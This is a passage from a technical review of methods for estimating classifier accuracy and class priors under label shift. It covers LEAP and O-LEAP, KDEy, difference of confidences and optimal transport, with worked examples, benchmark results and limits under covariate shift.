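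These designs also cover only a narrow range of shifts, because the priors always lie on a straight line between μ and ν, however many classes there are. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* adds a more realistic test with 77,000 records of people walking, running, cycling or travelling by car or bus, presented in the order in which they occurred over 11 days. Nobody chose the class proportions in that stream, and the distribution of records within each class may have changed over time.

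### Bag size and repeated items

The accuracy of a bag varies by chance even when the priors are exactly right. In the two-score example with 50% positives, an estimator given the exact priors and both exact recalls would still have a mean absolute error of about 3.1 points on bags of 100, 2.0 points on bags of 250 and 0.3 points on bags of 10,000.

This noise can hide real differences between methods. If a second estimator were always one point too high, its error on bags of 100 would be 3.2 points instead of 3.1. On bags of 10,000, it would be 1.0 instead of 0.3. Volpi and colleagues used bags of 100 in their main experiments. In a separate experiment, they varied the size from 10 to 10,000, and the gap between the leading methods changed with bag size.

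The pool may also have too few items to fill a large bag. The dataset with 2.1% positives that Moreo used has 5,473 items, and 30% of them form the test pool, so the pool contains about 34 positives. A bag of 250 items with 90% positives needs 225 positives. It can only be filled by sampling with replacement, and each positive then appears between six and seven times on average.

Repeating items makes a bag look more informative than it is. If the classifier's recall is 0.80 in the whole population, its recall on 34 positives has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Every bag drawn from this pool has the same sampling error, so drawing larger bags or more of them won't remove it. As bags grow, the distribution of inputs in each class approaches that of the pool, which may differ by chance from that of the validation data. Very large bags therefore may not approach pure label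 shift, although Volpi and colleagues suggest that they do. Their largest binary dataset leaves a test pool of about 1,640 items, so a bag of 10,000 repeats each item about six times on average.

*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) instead draws ten test sets at each prevalence, each without replacement. No item occurs twice in a test set, but the rarest class limits the set's size. With 34 positives in the pool, a test set that is 90% positive can hold only 37 items. Researchers must use small test sets, exclude extreme prevalences or accept repeated items. Results from studies that chose differently are hard to compare.

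The choice of priors can also change how classifiers rank. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) compared two text classifiers, Jev and DeBERTa-v3-large, under several sets of simulated priors. The effect of an EM correction was stable across these sets, but the difference between the two classifiers varied in size and changed sign on HateXplain, one of the five datasets.

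### What resampling by label cannot test

In all of these designs except the natural prevalence protocol and the real-time stream, the experimenter picks items by label alone, so the inputs within each class keep the same distribution, apart from chance variation. Volpi and colleagues state that their protocol enforces the label-shift assumption. Experimenters can use such a benchmark to measure how much error comes from small samples, poor calibration or an unstable matrix, but not to test whether label shift is a reasonable assumption for any real population.

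For the ASSISTments online tutoring data, resampling the earlier records to match the later share of positives would have given an accuracy of about 90% instead of the real 58.6%, because resampling keeps the old recall on negatives. An estimator that assumes label shift would have been accurate on the resampled data but wrong by more than 30 points on the real later data.

A low error on resampled data is therefore necessary for trusting such a method, but far from sufficient. The benchmark also favours some methods over others. It always satisfies the label shift assumption behind inversion and EM, but satisfies COT's assumption that class proportions stay the same only by chance.

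Resampling is useful because real changes mix several causes. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) gives an example from diabetes data, in which prevalence rose from 21.2% to 49.5% between two groups and the inputs also changed. A model that used prior knowledge from a language model seemed to beat the baseline by 0.089 on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Recalibrating the baseline raised its F1 by 0.166, which eliminated the advantage. The apparent benefit came from a decision threshold that happened to suit the new prevalence.

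Resampling can separate the effect of class proportions from the effect of other changes in the data. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested fake-news classifiers on articles that differed from the training articles, but the share of fake articles differed too. It therefore also measured F1 on subsamples with the same share of fake articles as the ordinary test set, where a fall in F1 cannot come from the class proportions.

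Resampling also permits exact comparisons, because the experimenter can set the size of the shift, repeat it a thousand times and give every method the same bags, as Moreo did, so that no method gets easier bags than another. A method that fails even when its assumption holds by construction is also unlikely to work elsewhere. These are good reasons to use the benchmark to choose among label-shift estimators, but they don't help decide whether to use one at all.

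### An estimator trained on the simulated shifts

One popular method depends on simulated shifts for its training as well as its testing. In the simplest form of difference of confidences, a one-point rise in average confidence raises the accuracy estimate by one point. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed the method and also gave it a second form, which learns from examples how confidence and accuracy move together:

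estimated accuracy = source accuracy − R(source average confidence − target average confidence)

R is a regression, usually a straight line, fitted to labelled samples that have undergone various shifts. For each sample, the researcher knows the change in average confidence and in accuracy.

If those samples come from the artificial prevalence protocol, R learns in the two-score example that accuracy falls as confidence rises. When positives fall from 50% to 10%, average confidence rises by 3 points and accuracy falls by 8, and both changes reverse when positives rise to 90%. All mixes in between lie on the same line, so R learns that accuracy falls by 2.67 points for each point that confidence rises. For a target with an average confidence of 0.83, it estimates 0.80 − 2.67 × 0.03 = 0.72, which is the true accuracy, while the simple form gave 0.83.

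The regression has in effect learned the label-shift assumption from its training samples. If the same scores arose from covariate shift, the true accuracy would be 0.83, but the regression would still estimate 0.72.

Fitting R on random samples from the source, without changing the class proportions, leads to a different assumption. If the classifier is calibrated, a sample with slightly higher average confidence also has higher accuracy, by the same amount on average. The line then has a slope of 1, and the method reduces to its simple form. However, average confidence varies little between these samples, so the slope is hard to measure. With 100 samples of 250 items from the two-score classifier, the slope's standard error is about 0.65.

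With more than two classes, the regression also depends on how often each mix occurs in training. Suppose a classifier has a mean confidence of 0.80 on both class A and class B, but its recall is 0.90 on A and 0.60 on B. A bag full of A and a bag full of B then have the same average confidence, so the regression can at best predict the average accuracy of the training bags with that confidence. If the test bags come from the same generator as the training bags, the errors balance out over many bags. If a real target consists mostly of B, the regression will consistently overestimate accuracy.

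To keep training and test shifts apart, Guillory and colleagues grouped similar shifts, fitted R on one group and tested it on another. In their main experiment, they trained on artificial corruptions of ImageNet photographs and tested on naturally different image collections, such as sketches. These were changes in the images rather than pure label shifts. On unfamiliar corruptions, the regressions on difference of confidences and on the Fréchet distance, a measure of how far the network's internal features have moved, both had an error of 3.9 points. On the natural collections, the error was 5.0 points for difference of confidences and 9.2 for plain average confidence, and the Fréchet regression did no better than average confidence. A test on shifts like those used in training would not have revealed this difference between the two regressions.

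In a comparison under label shift, Moreo trained the regression for difference of confidences on 100 samples of 250 validation items, drawn by the artificial prevalence protocol. He then tested every method on 100 samples of 250 drawn by the same protocol from other items. Difference of confidences came second of 11 methods, with an average rank of 4.17, behind LEAP at 4.05 and ahead of average thresholded confidence at 5.65. Average thresholded confidence uses only the original validation data, so part of the gap between it and difference of confidences may reflect the extra information in the training samples. Moreo concedes that one might legitimately argue that difference of confidences had an advantage.

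In the same study's covariate-shift experiments, which mixed reviews from two sources, the regression could train only on plain random samples because the researcher had no labels from the second source. Difference of confidences still had the best average rank of the 14 methods (4.70), but its lead over average thresholded confidence (5.03) was not statistically significant. We would expect this narrower lead if matched training samples had helped in the earlier experiment, but the datasets, classifiers and competing methods also differed. A cleaner test would keep the bags fixed and train the regression on samples from a different generator, such as tweak-one shift or Dirichlet priors with a large α.

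## Solving for the full table of predicted and true labels

Inversion and EM estimate the new class priors, and weighting the source recalls by those priors gives the accuracy. LEAP, which Volpi and colleagues restrict to anti-causal problems, estimates the target's whole confusion matrix. A single calculation then gives every score defined on that matrix, including precision and F1. The LEAP experiments are also the most direct comparison of accuracy estimators under label shift.

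### Four groups of equations

The confusion matrix here contains joint frequencies, with predicted classes as rows and true classes as columns. Let c_ij be the share of target items that get the label i and belong to class j. With n classes, there are n² unknown shares. Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2024), in *A Simple Method for Classifier Accuracy Prediction under Prior Probability Shift*, set out four groups of linear equations for them:

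1. The entries sum to one: Σ_i Σ_j c_ij = 1.
2. Each row adds up to the observed share of items with that label: Σ_j c_ij = s_i.
3. The rates within each true class match the source: c_ij = P(ŷ = i | y = j) Σ_k c_kj.
4. Each column adds up to the estimated prior of that class: Σ_i c_ij = q_j.

The row totals are counts of the classifier's predicted labels. The rates and column totals can both be wrong, because the rates depend on the label-shift assumption and a limited number of source labels, and the column totals depend on a separate estimate of the priors.

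In the two-score example with 10% positives, the solution is:

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Labelled negative | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The accuracy is 0.09 + 0.63 = 0.72. The precision of a "positive" label is 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25. F1 is 0.39, compared with 0.82 on the source.

### Three ways to solve them

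The four groups contain 1 + n + n² + n = (n + 1)² equations, which is more than the number of unknowns. With two classes, there are nine equations for four unknowns.

The simplest solution, S-LEAP, multiplies each entry of the source matrix by the prior ratio of its true class:

c_ij = P(ŷ = i, y = j) × q_j / p_j

The diagonal of S-LEAP's table sums to Σ_j q_j r_j, so its accuracy estimate is the familiar average of the recalls r_j, weighted by the estimated priors q_j. S-LEAP uses the classifier's labels on the target only if the method for estimating the priors uses them.

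The original LEAP keeps n² independent equations, with some from every group. With two classes, they have the solution

accuracy = 1 − s_1 + q_1 (2r_1 − 1)

F1 = 2 q_1 r_1 / (s_1 + q_1)

For the example, the first formula gives 1 − 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.72.

If the priors come from inverting the confusion matrix, this formula and S-LEAP always agree, because inversion sets the priors so that the row totals fit. The extra equations matter only when the priors come from another source. Suppose a bag of 100 items contains 10 positives. Nine of them get a high score, as expected, but 33 negatives also get a high score by chance, instead of the expected 27. The classifier then labels 42 items positive, and 66 of its 100 labels are correct. Inversion attributes the extra high scores to extra positives, so it raises the prior to 0.20 and estimates an accuracy of 0.74. With the correct prior of 0.10,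 S-LEAP gives 0.72, while the formula above gives 1 − 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.66, the true accuracy.

The same formula is more sensitive to errors in the prior. Suppose that 36% of items get a high score, as expected, but the estimated prior is 0.16 instead of 0.10:

| Method | True positives | Missed positives | False positives | True negatives | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.270 | 0.630 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
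| S-LEAP | 0.144 | 0.016 | 0.252 | 0.588 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Original LEAP | 0.144 | 0.016 | 0.216 | 0.624 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| O-LEAP | 0.127 | 0.026 | 0.243 | 0.603 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

S-LEAP's table implies that the classifier labelled 39.6% of items positive, but the observed share is 36%. The original LEAP keeps the equation for recall on positives and drops the one for recall on negatives, so it has to remove false positives to match the observed share. Keeping the equation for negatives and dropping the one for positives would give an accuracy of 0.70. S-LEAP's accuracy estimate is always midway between the estimates from these two choices.

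O-LEAP, which Volpi and colleagues added in 2025, uses all (n + 1)² equations. It finds the table with entries between 0 and 1 that minimizes the sum of squared errors over them. In the example, the equations conflict, and O-LEAP spreads the disagreement over all of them, which lowers the implied prior from 0.16 to 0.153. Redundant equations help with noisy data because each adds partly separate evidence, and because the result no longer depends on which class's equations were left out. However, O-LEAP weights all equations equally. Its table has 37.0% of items labelled positive, although the observed 36% is an exact count and only the other quantities are uncertain.

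On a real chess dataset with 15 classes, Volpi and colleagues found that the original LEAP made more of its errors in the row and column of the first class, whose equations it drops. O-LEAP's errors were more even, with fewer on the diagonal, which determines accuracy. O-LEAP also has the largest system to solve, with 10,201 equations for 10,000 unknowns when there are 100 classes. Most coefficients are zero, so software designed for such systems took at most 0.1 seconds in the experiments.

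### Priors from densities of scores

LEAP can use priors from any estimator. The best versions use KDEy, which *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* introduced. KDEy finds the mixture of source classes whose distribution of probability vectors is closest to the target's.

Earlier methods of this kind described each distribution with histograms. With two classes, one histogram of the probability of "positive" is enough. With more classes, they used a separate histogram for each class's probability, which loses the connections between them. For example, take three items with these probabilities for four classes:

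- (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2)

In every item, the second probability is slightly above the first. The following items lack that pattern but have exactly the same four histograms:

- (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2), (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1)

A joint histogram of all the probabilities would preserve the pattern, but with 28 classes and eight bins it would need 23,535,820 cells, and nearly all of them would be empty.

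KDEy replaces the cells with smooth curves. It places a small bell curve K of width h around the probability vector of each source item and averages the curves within each class:

density of class j at v = mean of K(v − f(x_i)) over source items of class j

The version used in LEAP then chooses the priors that maximize the likelihood of the target's probability vectors:

Σ_i log Σ_j q_j × (density of class j at f(x_i))

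EM also maximizes a likelihood, but it assumes that the classifier's probabilities are correct. KDEy doesn't need calibrated probabilities, because it measures how often each class produces each kind of probability vector. When the two-score classifier's probabilities were distorted, EM estimated that every item was positive. With narrow curves, KDEy would still correctly estimate that 10% were positive, because the distortion changes the scores' values but 90% of positives and 30% of negatives still get the higher score.

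The width h requires some care because very narrow curves describe only the source items and very wide ones make the classes look alike. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* notes that the maximum-likelihood version has proved robust to this choice. According to *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026), it was also among the strongest versions in the original experiments, where KDEy generally beat the histogram methods. Moreo compared estimates of the priors under label shift on ten binary datasets with four types of classifier. KDEy had the best average rank, 4.09, followed by soft inversion at 4.50 and EM with bias-corrected calibration at 4.59.

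In the 2025 version of LEAP, KDEy uses the scores of a separate small neural network trained on the validation data, not those of the classifier under test. A weak classifier therefore doesn't necessarily lead to bad priors, and the counts of its predicted labels add information that the priors don't already contain.

### The comparison with other estimators

Volpi and colleagues tested LEAP on 29 binary and 24 multiclass tabular datasets, each with between 150 and about a million items. For each dataset, they trained classifiers using logistic regression, nearest neighbours, support vector machines, neural networks and random forests. The classifiers learned from 35% of the data, the accuracy estimators used another 35% as labelled validation data, and the rest formed the test pool. They drew 1,000 bags of 100 items from each pool, choosing each bag's class proportions uniformly at random.

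The competing methods included the source accuracy, average thresholded confidence and the regression form of difference of confidences. Two others, the dispersion score and the nuclear norm, also use regressions. The dispersion score measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in the feature space, and the nuclear norm combines the classifier's confidence with how evenly it spreads its predictions over the classes. L-CBPE calibrates the confidences for the target with LaSCal, then fills in the confusion matrix with their averages. The last method, Q-COT, is a version of optimal transport.

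O-LEAP with KDEy priors was the most accurate method on average and was most often best or statistically tied for best, in both binary and multiclass problems. It clearly outperformed S-LEAP, which was only slightly better on average than the original LEAP with the same priors. Difference of confidences was the strongest competing method.

The 2024 study gives average errors for the original LEAP on the same number of binary datasets, again with 1,000 bags of 100. The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points:

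| Classifier | Source accuracy | Average thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | LEAP with inversion | LEAP with KDEy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10.8 | 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 13.2 | 14.8 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Support vector machine | 17.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Neural network | 8.7 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

LEAP with KDEy had the smallest average error for every classifier, 6% to 20% below that of difference of confidences. Its advantage came largely from KDEy's better priors. With inversion instead of KDEy, LEAP did worse than difference of confidences for three of the four classifiers.

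The averages also hide some large errors. For a support vector machine on data about white wines, LEAP with KDEy was off by 36.7 points, while difference of confidences was off by 15.6 and the source accuracy by 28.2. With nearest neighbours, difference of confidences was the best method on 13 datasets and LEAP with KDEy on seven. All the methods tended to make larger errors on less accurate classifiers, where users most need a reliable estimate, although this tendency was weakest for LEAP with KDEy.

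The evidence is less settled for more than two classes. In preliminary tests on 21 multiclass datasets, Volpi and colleagues found no significant difference among the methods, including the source accuracy. In the larger 2025 study, the results favoured O-LEAP, but every method became less accurate under large shifts. LEAP with inversion did much worse with many classes than with two. For binary data, the source accuracy was often the best estimate when the priors had hardly changed, because any correction then adds only noise.

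LEAP's advantage was clearer for F1. On the binary datasets, the F1 estimates from difference of confidences were usually worse than those from every version of LEAP. Difference of confidences has to fit a new regression for each score, and F1 is hard to fit because it does not change in proportion to the number of errors.

Moreo, one of LEAP's developers, also tried a more direct way to fill in the table. It splits the target items by predicted label and estimates the share of positives in each part, which gives the precision of each label. Moreo proves that this yields the exact accuracy if the estimated shares are exact. In practice, the method had an average rank of 6.12 with KDEy under label shift, compared with 4.05 for LEAP. The two-score example may explain why. All items labelled positive there have the same score, so the score can't separate the true positives from the false ones.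 LEAP avoids this problem because it estimates the priors from all the items together.

All these tests used data resampled to satisfy the label-shift assumption. When Moreo tested LEAP under covariate shift, its estimates were no better than assuming the source accuracy.

### How much better priors would help

To find out how much of O-LEAP's error comes from the priors, Volpi and colleagues gave it the true priors. The improvement over KDEy's estimates was fairly small. When they instead used the shares of the predicted labels as priors, the results were much worse.

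KDEy comes so close partly because an error in the prior usually changes the accuracy estimate by much less than the error itself. In the two-score example, S-LEAP's estimate changes by only a fifth as much. Volpi and colleagues found little or no correlation between the error in the priors and the error in the accuracy estimate on most of the datasets they examined.

The errors that remained with true priors came from chance variation. They were largest on the smallest dataset, which has 150 flowers, a third of them positive. Its validation set contains only about 17 positives for estimating recall.

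Larger bags reduced the error of O-LEAP more than that of its main rival, difference of confidences. Volpi and colleagues varied the bag size from 10 to 10,000 on the three largest binary and the three largest multiclass datasets. O-LEAP generally kept improving, though unevenly, while difference of confidences often stopped improving early. On a dataset with 2.1% positives, difference of confidences levelled off at about 100 items. Its regression gives the same estimate to different class mixes with the same average confidence, and more data cannot correct that. Difference of confidences still did about as well as O-LEAP on the white wine dataset, and better in large bags on a dataset of poker hands.

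### Intervals that are too narrow

An accuracy estimate is more useful with a reliable range around it. Volpi and colleagues computed ranges by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the observed items with replacement and repeating the estimate on each sample. They used bags of 500 items and 500 resamples per bag, with logistic regression on the binary datasets. O-LEAP's intervals were narrower than those of difference of confidences but contained the true accuracy less often. This coverage was rather low for both methods, even though the estimates were usually close to the true accuracy.

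One likely cause is that the procedure resampled only the target bags, which left out the uncertainty in recalls estimated from a limited number of source labels. In the two-score example with 10% positives, 500 target items and 1,000 labelled items of each class, the target sample contributes only about 15% of the variance of the inversion estimate. A nominal 95% interval based on that part alone would contain the population's true accuracy only about 54% of the time. Resampling the validation data as well, or using Ziegler and Czyż's Bayesian model, would include the missing uncertainty. Until someone tests such intervals for O-LEAP, its bootstrap ranges are a poor basis for decisions about safety.

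### Optimal transport with estimated priors

Volpi and colleagues adapted COT to label shift in a method they call Q-COT. It first estimates the target priors with KDEy, then resamples the labelled data to match them, so the class totals no longer come from the source. The rest of the calculation is the same as in COT.

Q-COT held up fairly well as the shift grew on the binary datasets, so the new totals address part of the problem. But Volpi and colleagues count it among the weaker competing methods, behind difference of confidences. In the multiclass tests, Q-COT had the smallest error at the two highest levels of shift, but this result is less reliable because few datasets allow shifts that large.

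The two-score example shows what the new totals leave uncorrected. Here COT uses the true target priors, as Q-COT would if its estimates were perfect:

| Positives in target | COT with source priors | COT with true target priors | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.725 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.725 | 0.88 |

With 90% positives, using the correct priors removes less than half of the error in COT's estimate, because the transport costs still come from probabilities calibrated on the source. COT counts each item predicted positive as a quarter of an error, although only 3.6% of these predictions are now wrong. It also has to match 6% of the items from "negative" to "positive", counting each as 0.875 of an error. With 10% positives, the original COT estimate was nearly right by coincidence, and the correct priors make it slightly worse.

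Correcting the probabilities for the target as well would not solve the problem. With 10% positives, COT's estimate would then be 0.85. A high score would mean only a 25% chance of "positive", but the classifier would still label those items positive. COT uses only the probabilities and the class totals, so its estimate would no longer reflect the labels the classifier gave. LEAP includes those labels in its row totals and recalls.

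### Choosing a classifier for each test set

Developers usually train many candidate classifiers and keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation data. Under label shift, a different candidate may be best for each new batch. Volpi and colleagues therefore keep all the candidates, use O-LEAP to estimate each one's accuracy on the unlabelled batch, and label the batch using the one with the highest estimate. They call this transductive model selection.

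The candidates were logistic regressions, nearest-neighbour classifiers, support vector machines and neural networks with various settings. The settings for the logistic regressions and support vector machines included class weights, so different candidates favoured different classes. The tests again used 1,000 bags of 100 items per dataset. Choosing a classifier for each bag gave an average accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 74.5% for ordinary selection and 74.3% for a neural network with default settings.

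The effect varied greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary selection | Selection for each bag |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 49.6% | 76.9% |
| Yeast | 64.1% | 75.6% |
| Mammograms | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| Phishing | 80.6% | 74.3% |
| Wine quality | 42.3% | 34.9% |

The two selection methods performed about equally well when the priors had barely changed. Under large shifts, selection for each bag was clearly better and came close to an ideal rule that always picks the best candidate.

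The largest gain in the table is on the credit data, where accuracy rises from 49.6% with ordinary selection to 76.9%. Most of this gain requires no better ability to tell good borrowers from bad ones. When the share of positives is uniformly random, a classifier that always predicts the same class is right half the time on average, which is about what ordinary selection scores. Someone who knew the more common class in each bag, and gave every item that label, would average 75%.

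Correcting a classifier's labels with EM also adapts its predictions to the new priors, and it needs only one trained model. Volpi and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison, so it is unclear how much keeping a pool of candidate models helps.

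## When the inputs within a class change too

Inversion, EM and LEAP all require something to stay fixed within each true class. Resampling a benchmark by label guarantees this, but hospital data may not satisfy it. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLSbench* that even a change in disease prevalence, the standard example of label shift, can violate the assumption. During the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatment protocols, the ages of the infected and the virus itself.

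### What has to stay fixed

Some methods need less stability than others:

| What stays fixed within each true class | What this is enough for |
|---|---|
| The rates of the predicted labels, P(ŷ given y) | Inversion with label counts, and the accuracy estimate Σ_j q_j r_j |
| The distribution of the scores, P(f(x) given y) | Also soft inversion, KDEy, and EM if the classifier is calibrated on the source |
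| The distribution of the inputs, P(x given y), which is full label shift | The same methods with any other classifier as well |

Each condition implies the one above it, because the label depends only on the scores and the scores depend only on the input. The reverse does not hold. To see why, split the high score of the two-score example into "very high" and "fairly high":

| Score on the source | Positives | Negatives |
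|---|---|---|
| Very high | 60% | 10% |
| Fairly high | 30% | 20% |
| Low | 10% | 70% |

Suppose half the target items are positive, as before, but the positives have become less typical, so 30% of them get a very high score and 60% a fairly high one. The classifier labels both of these groups positive, so its recalls are still 0.90 and 0.70, and inversion with label counts correctly gives 50% positives and an accuracy of 0.80. Soft inversion gives 41% positives and EM gives 38%, because both treat the drop in very high scores as a drop in positives. Their accuracy estimates fall to 0.78.

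EM beat inversion in experiments that kept each class's score distribution fixed. When those distributions change, a method that uses more of the information in the score can also be affected more by the change.

### The same scores with different accuracies

Even the weakest condition can fail. Suppose half the target items are positive in the original two-score example, but recall on positives drops from 0.90 to 0.60. The share of items with high scores falls from 60% to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 45%. Inversion then estimates the share of positives as (0.45 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.25 and the accuracy as 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.75, but the true accuracy is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65.

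A pure label shift to 25% positives would also produce 45% high scores, and in that case 0.75 would be correct. Many other combinations fit equally well, even if recall on negatives stays at 0.70:

| Positives in target | Recall on positives | High scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.90 | 45% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 45% | 0.65 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 45% | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.45 | 45% | 0.45 |

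More detailed data may not help. Recall would fall to exactly 0.60 if half the positives came to look just like negatives, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. In the clinic, these could be patients who arrive so early in their illness that their X-rays still look healthy. Write P_1 and P_0 for the source distributions of positive and negative inputs. The target inputs then have the distribution

0.5 × (0.5 P_1 + 0.5 P_0) + 0.5 P_0 = 0.25 P_1 + 0.75 P_0

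This is also the distribution after a label shift to 25% positives. The two targets have the same distribution of X-rays, so no classifier or statistical test can tell them apart without labels. The general impossibility result allowed for such cases, and this one requires only a plausible change in who visits the clinic.

Labeling a few low-scoring patients would show whether the cause is label shift or a fall in recall. Under label shift, about 5% of low-scoring patients would have pneumonia, so we would expect about one case among 20. If recall has fallen, 36% would have it, and we would expect about seven.

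For two classes, we can write down the error of inversion. Let Δr be the change in recall on positives and Δa the change in the false positive rate. With q for the true share of positives,

error in the prior = [q Δr + (1 − q) Δa] / (r_1 + r_0 − 1)

error in the accuracy = (error in the prior) × (r_1 − r_0) − q Δr + (1 − q) Δa

In the example, the estimated prior is off by 0.5 × (−0.3) / 0.6 = −0.25, and the accuracy estimate is off by −0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 = +0.10. The old recall alone makes the accuracy estimate 15 points too high, and the wrong prior happens to lower it by 5. Combining the true prior of 50% with the old recalls would give an estimate of 0.80, which is further from the true accuracy than 0.75.

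### What a test of label shift can detect

With only two possible scores, label shift can explain any share of high scores between 30% and 90%, but finer scores make a test possible. If the scores fall into K groups and there are k classes, the target data give K − 1 independent frequencies. Adjusting the class priors can fit k − 1 of these, and the remaining K − k can reveal that label shift doesn't hold.

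With the three scores above, one frequency is left to check for label shift after estimating the class proportions. Suppose recall on positives falls to 0.60 because half of those with very high scores now get low ones, so positives split 30%, 30% and 40%. If half the items are positive, the target has 20% very high, 25% fairly high and 55% low scores. The best-fitting mixture of the source classes has 22% positives and would give 21.2%, 22.2% and 56.5%. If the source rates are known exactly, a standard chi-squared test at the 5% level would reject label shift about a third of the time with 500 target items and about 85% of the time with 2,000.

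Rejecting the mixture model does not give a better estimate. The best-fitting mixture still implies an accuracy of about 0.74, and the test does not show which class changed. The test also has no power when half the positives look just like negatives, because some mixture then fits perfectly.

The test that Lipton and colleagues ran on handwritten digits compares only the predicted labels. It would detect the fall in high scores from 60% to 45%, but because it assumes label shift, anyone using it would attribute the fall to new priors. It would not detect changes that leave the proportions of predicted labels the same. If recall on positives fell to 0.80 and the false positive rate rose to 0.40, 60% of the items would still get a high score when half were positive, but accuracy would be 0.70 instead of 0.80.

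Their proposal to reweight the source items and compare their features with the target's is a true goodness-of-fit test. It can detect changes that don't show up in the predicted labels, but not positives that have become indistinguishable from negatives. Garg and colleagues note that finite samples also make it hard to verify that the source and target distributions within each class are close.

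### Calibration, priors and accuracy as one problem

Moreo proves for two classes that a perfect solution to any one of three problems would solve the other two: calibrating a classifier for the target, estimating the target priors and estimating accuracy. In the two-class case, then, these limits apply to all three.

The proof imagines three oracles, each of which gives perfect answers for any unlabelled set of items. One calibrates a given classifier on the set, one reports the share of positives, and one reports the classifier's accuracy. Four constructions connect them:

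- From calibration to priors: average the calibrated probabilities of "positive". Among items with the same probability, that probability is the share of positives, so the average is the share in the whole set.
- From priors to calibration: group the items by their original score, ask for the share of positives in each group, and use that share as the new probability.
- From calibration to accuracy: split the items by predicted label and calibrate each part separately. Add up the probabilities of "positive" in the first part and of "negative" in the second, and divide by the number of items.
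- From accuracy to priors: split the items in the same way. Accuracy among items labelled positive is their share of positives, and one minus the accuracy among items labelled negative is the share of positives there.

The two remaining directions follow by chaining these steps. In the example where recall fell to 0.60, the classifier labels 45 of every 100 items positive, and 30 of those labels are right. It labels the other 55 negative, of which 35 are right and 20 are missed positives. An accuracy oracle would return 30/45 and 35/55 for the two groups, and the last construction would give a prior of 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, which is correct.

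These oracles are so powerful that the one for priors, given a set with a single item, would reveal that item's class. The theorem therefore does not make any of the three problems easier. Nor does the equivalence hold for real methods, because an error that is harmless for one purpose may matter for another. Suppose the classifier labels half the items positive, and a calibrator puts the probability of "positive" 0.1 too high for those items and 0.1 too low for the others. The two errors cancel in the estimated prior, but the accuracy estimate is 0.1 too high.

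Moreo's experiments seem to include an example. TransCal, a calibration method for covariate shift, gave the best estimates of the class proportions under that shift. However, it was among the worst methods for estimating accuracy. Moreo suspects that its probabilities are right on average over a whole dataset but uninformative within each predicted label.

### Reviews from another website

To simulate covariate shift, Moreo used film reviews from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp, each labelled positive or negative. IMDb reviews are usually long and written by ordinary users, while Rotten Tomatoes reviews are short and written by critics. He trained classifiers on reviews from one source, using three language models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa). He then built 100 test sets of 250 reviews each, which moved in small steps from the training source to another. With six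 ordered pairs of sources and three models, this gave 1,800 test sets.

All three collections have equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the class priors hardly change in these tests, but the kind of text within each class does. A method that assumes label shift treats any change in the scores as the result of new priors, which is wrong here.

The table compares the results with those on tabular data resampled to produce label shift. The figures are mean absolute errors in percentage points, averaged over all datasets and classifiers:

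| Method | Label shift | Mixed reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 11.3 | 5.0 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 7.9 | 3.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| LEAP | 4.7 | 4.9 |

Under label shift, LEAP's error is less than half that of the source accuracy, but on the mixed reviews the two errors are nearly equal. The columns differ in data and classifiers as well as in the type of shift, so only comparisons within a column are reliable.

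The errors also depended heavily on the training source. When classifiers trained on film reviews were applied to Yelp, the source accuracy was off by only two or three points. Moreo suggests that Yelp reviews are easier to classify, which may offset the effect of the unfamiliar text. The errors were much larger in the opposite direction. For RoBERTa trained on Yelp and tested on mixtures with Rotten Tomatoes, the source accuracy was off by 11.3 points and LEAP by 9.9, but average thresholded confidence was off by only 2.6.

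Moreo also split the reviews by predicted label and averaged the classifier's probabilities in each part. For estimating accuracy, this is the same as taking the average confidence. The mean error was 6.4 points for BERT, 3.4 for DistilBERT and 2.8 for RoBERTa, and the method's overall ranking did not differ significantly from that of the two best methods. The differences between the three models suggest that not all of them stayed calibrated on the new reviews.

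To his surprise, replacing LEAP's usual KDEy priors with averaged probabilities, which suit covariate shift, raised its mean error from 4.9 to 6.3 points. The example with a recall of 0.60 suggests why. The true accuracy there is 0.65, but the original LEAP formula gives 1 − 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.75 with inversion's wrong prior of 0.25, and 1 − 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.95 with the true prior of 0.50. LEAP's other equations still contain the old recall, so correcting the prior alone can make the estimate worse.

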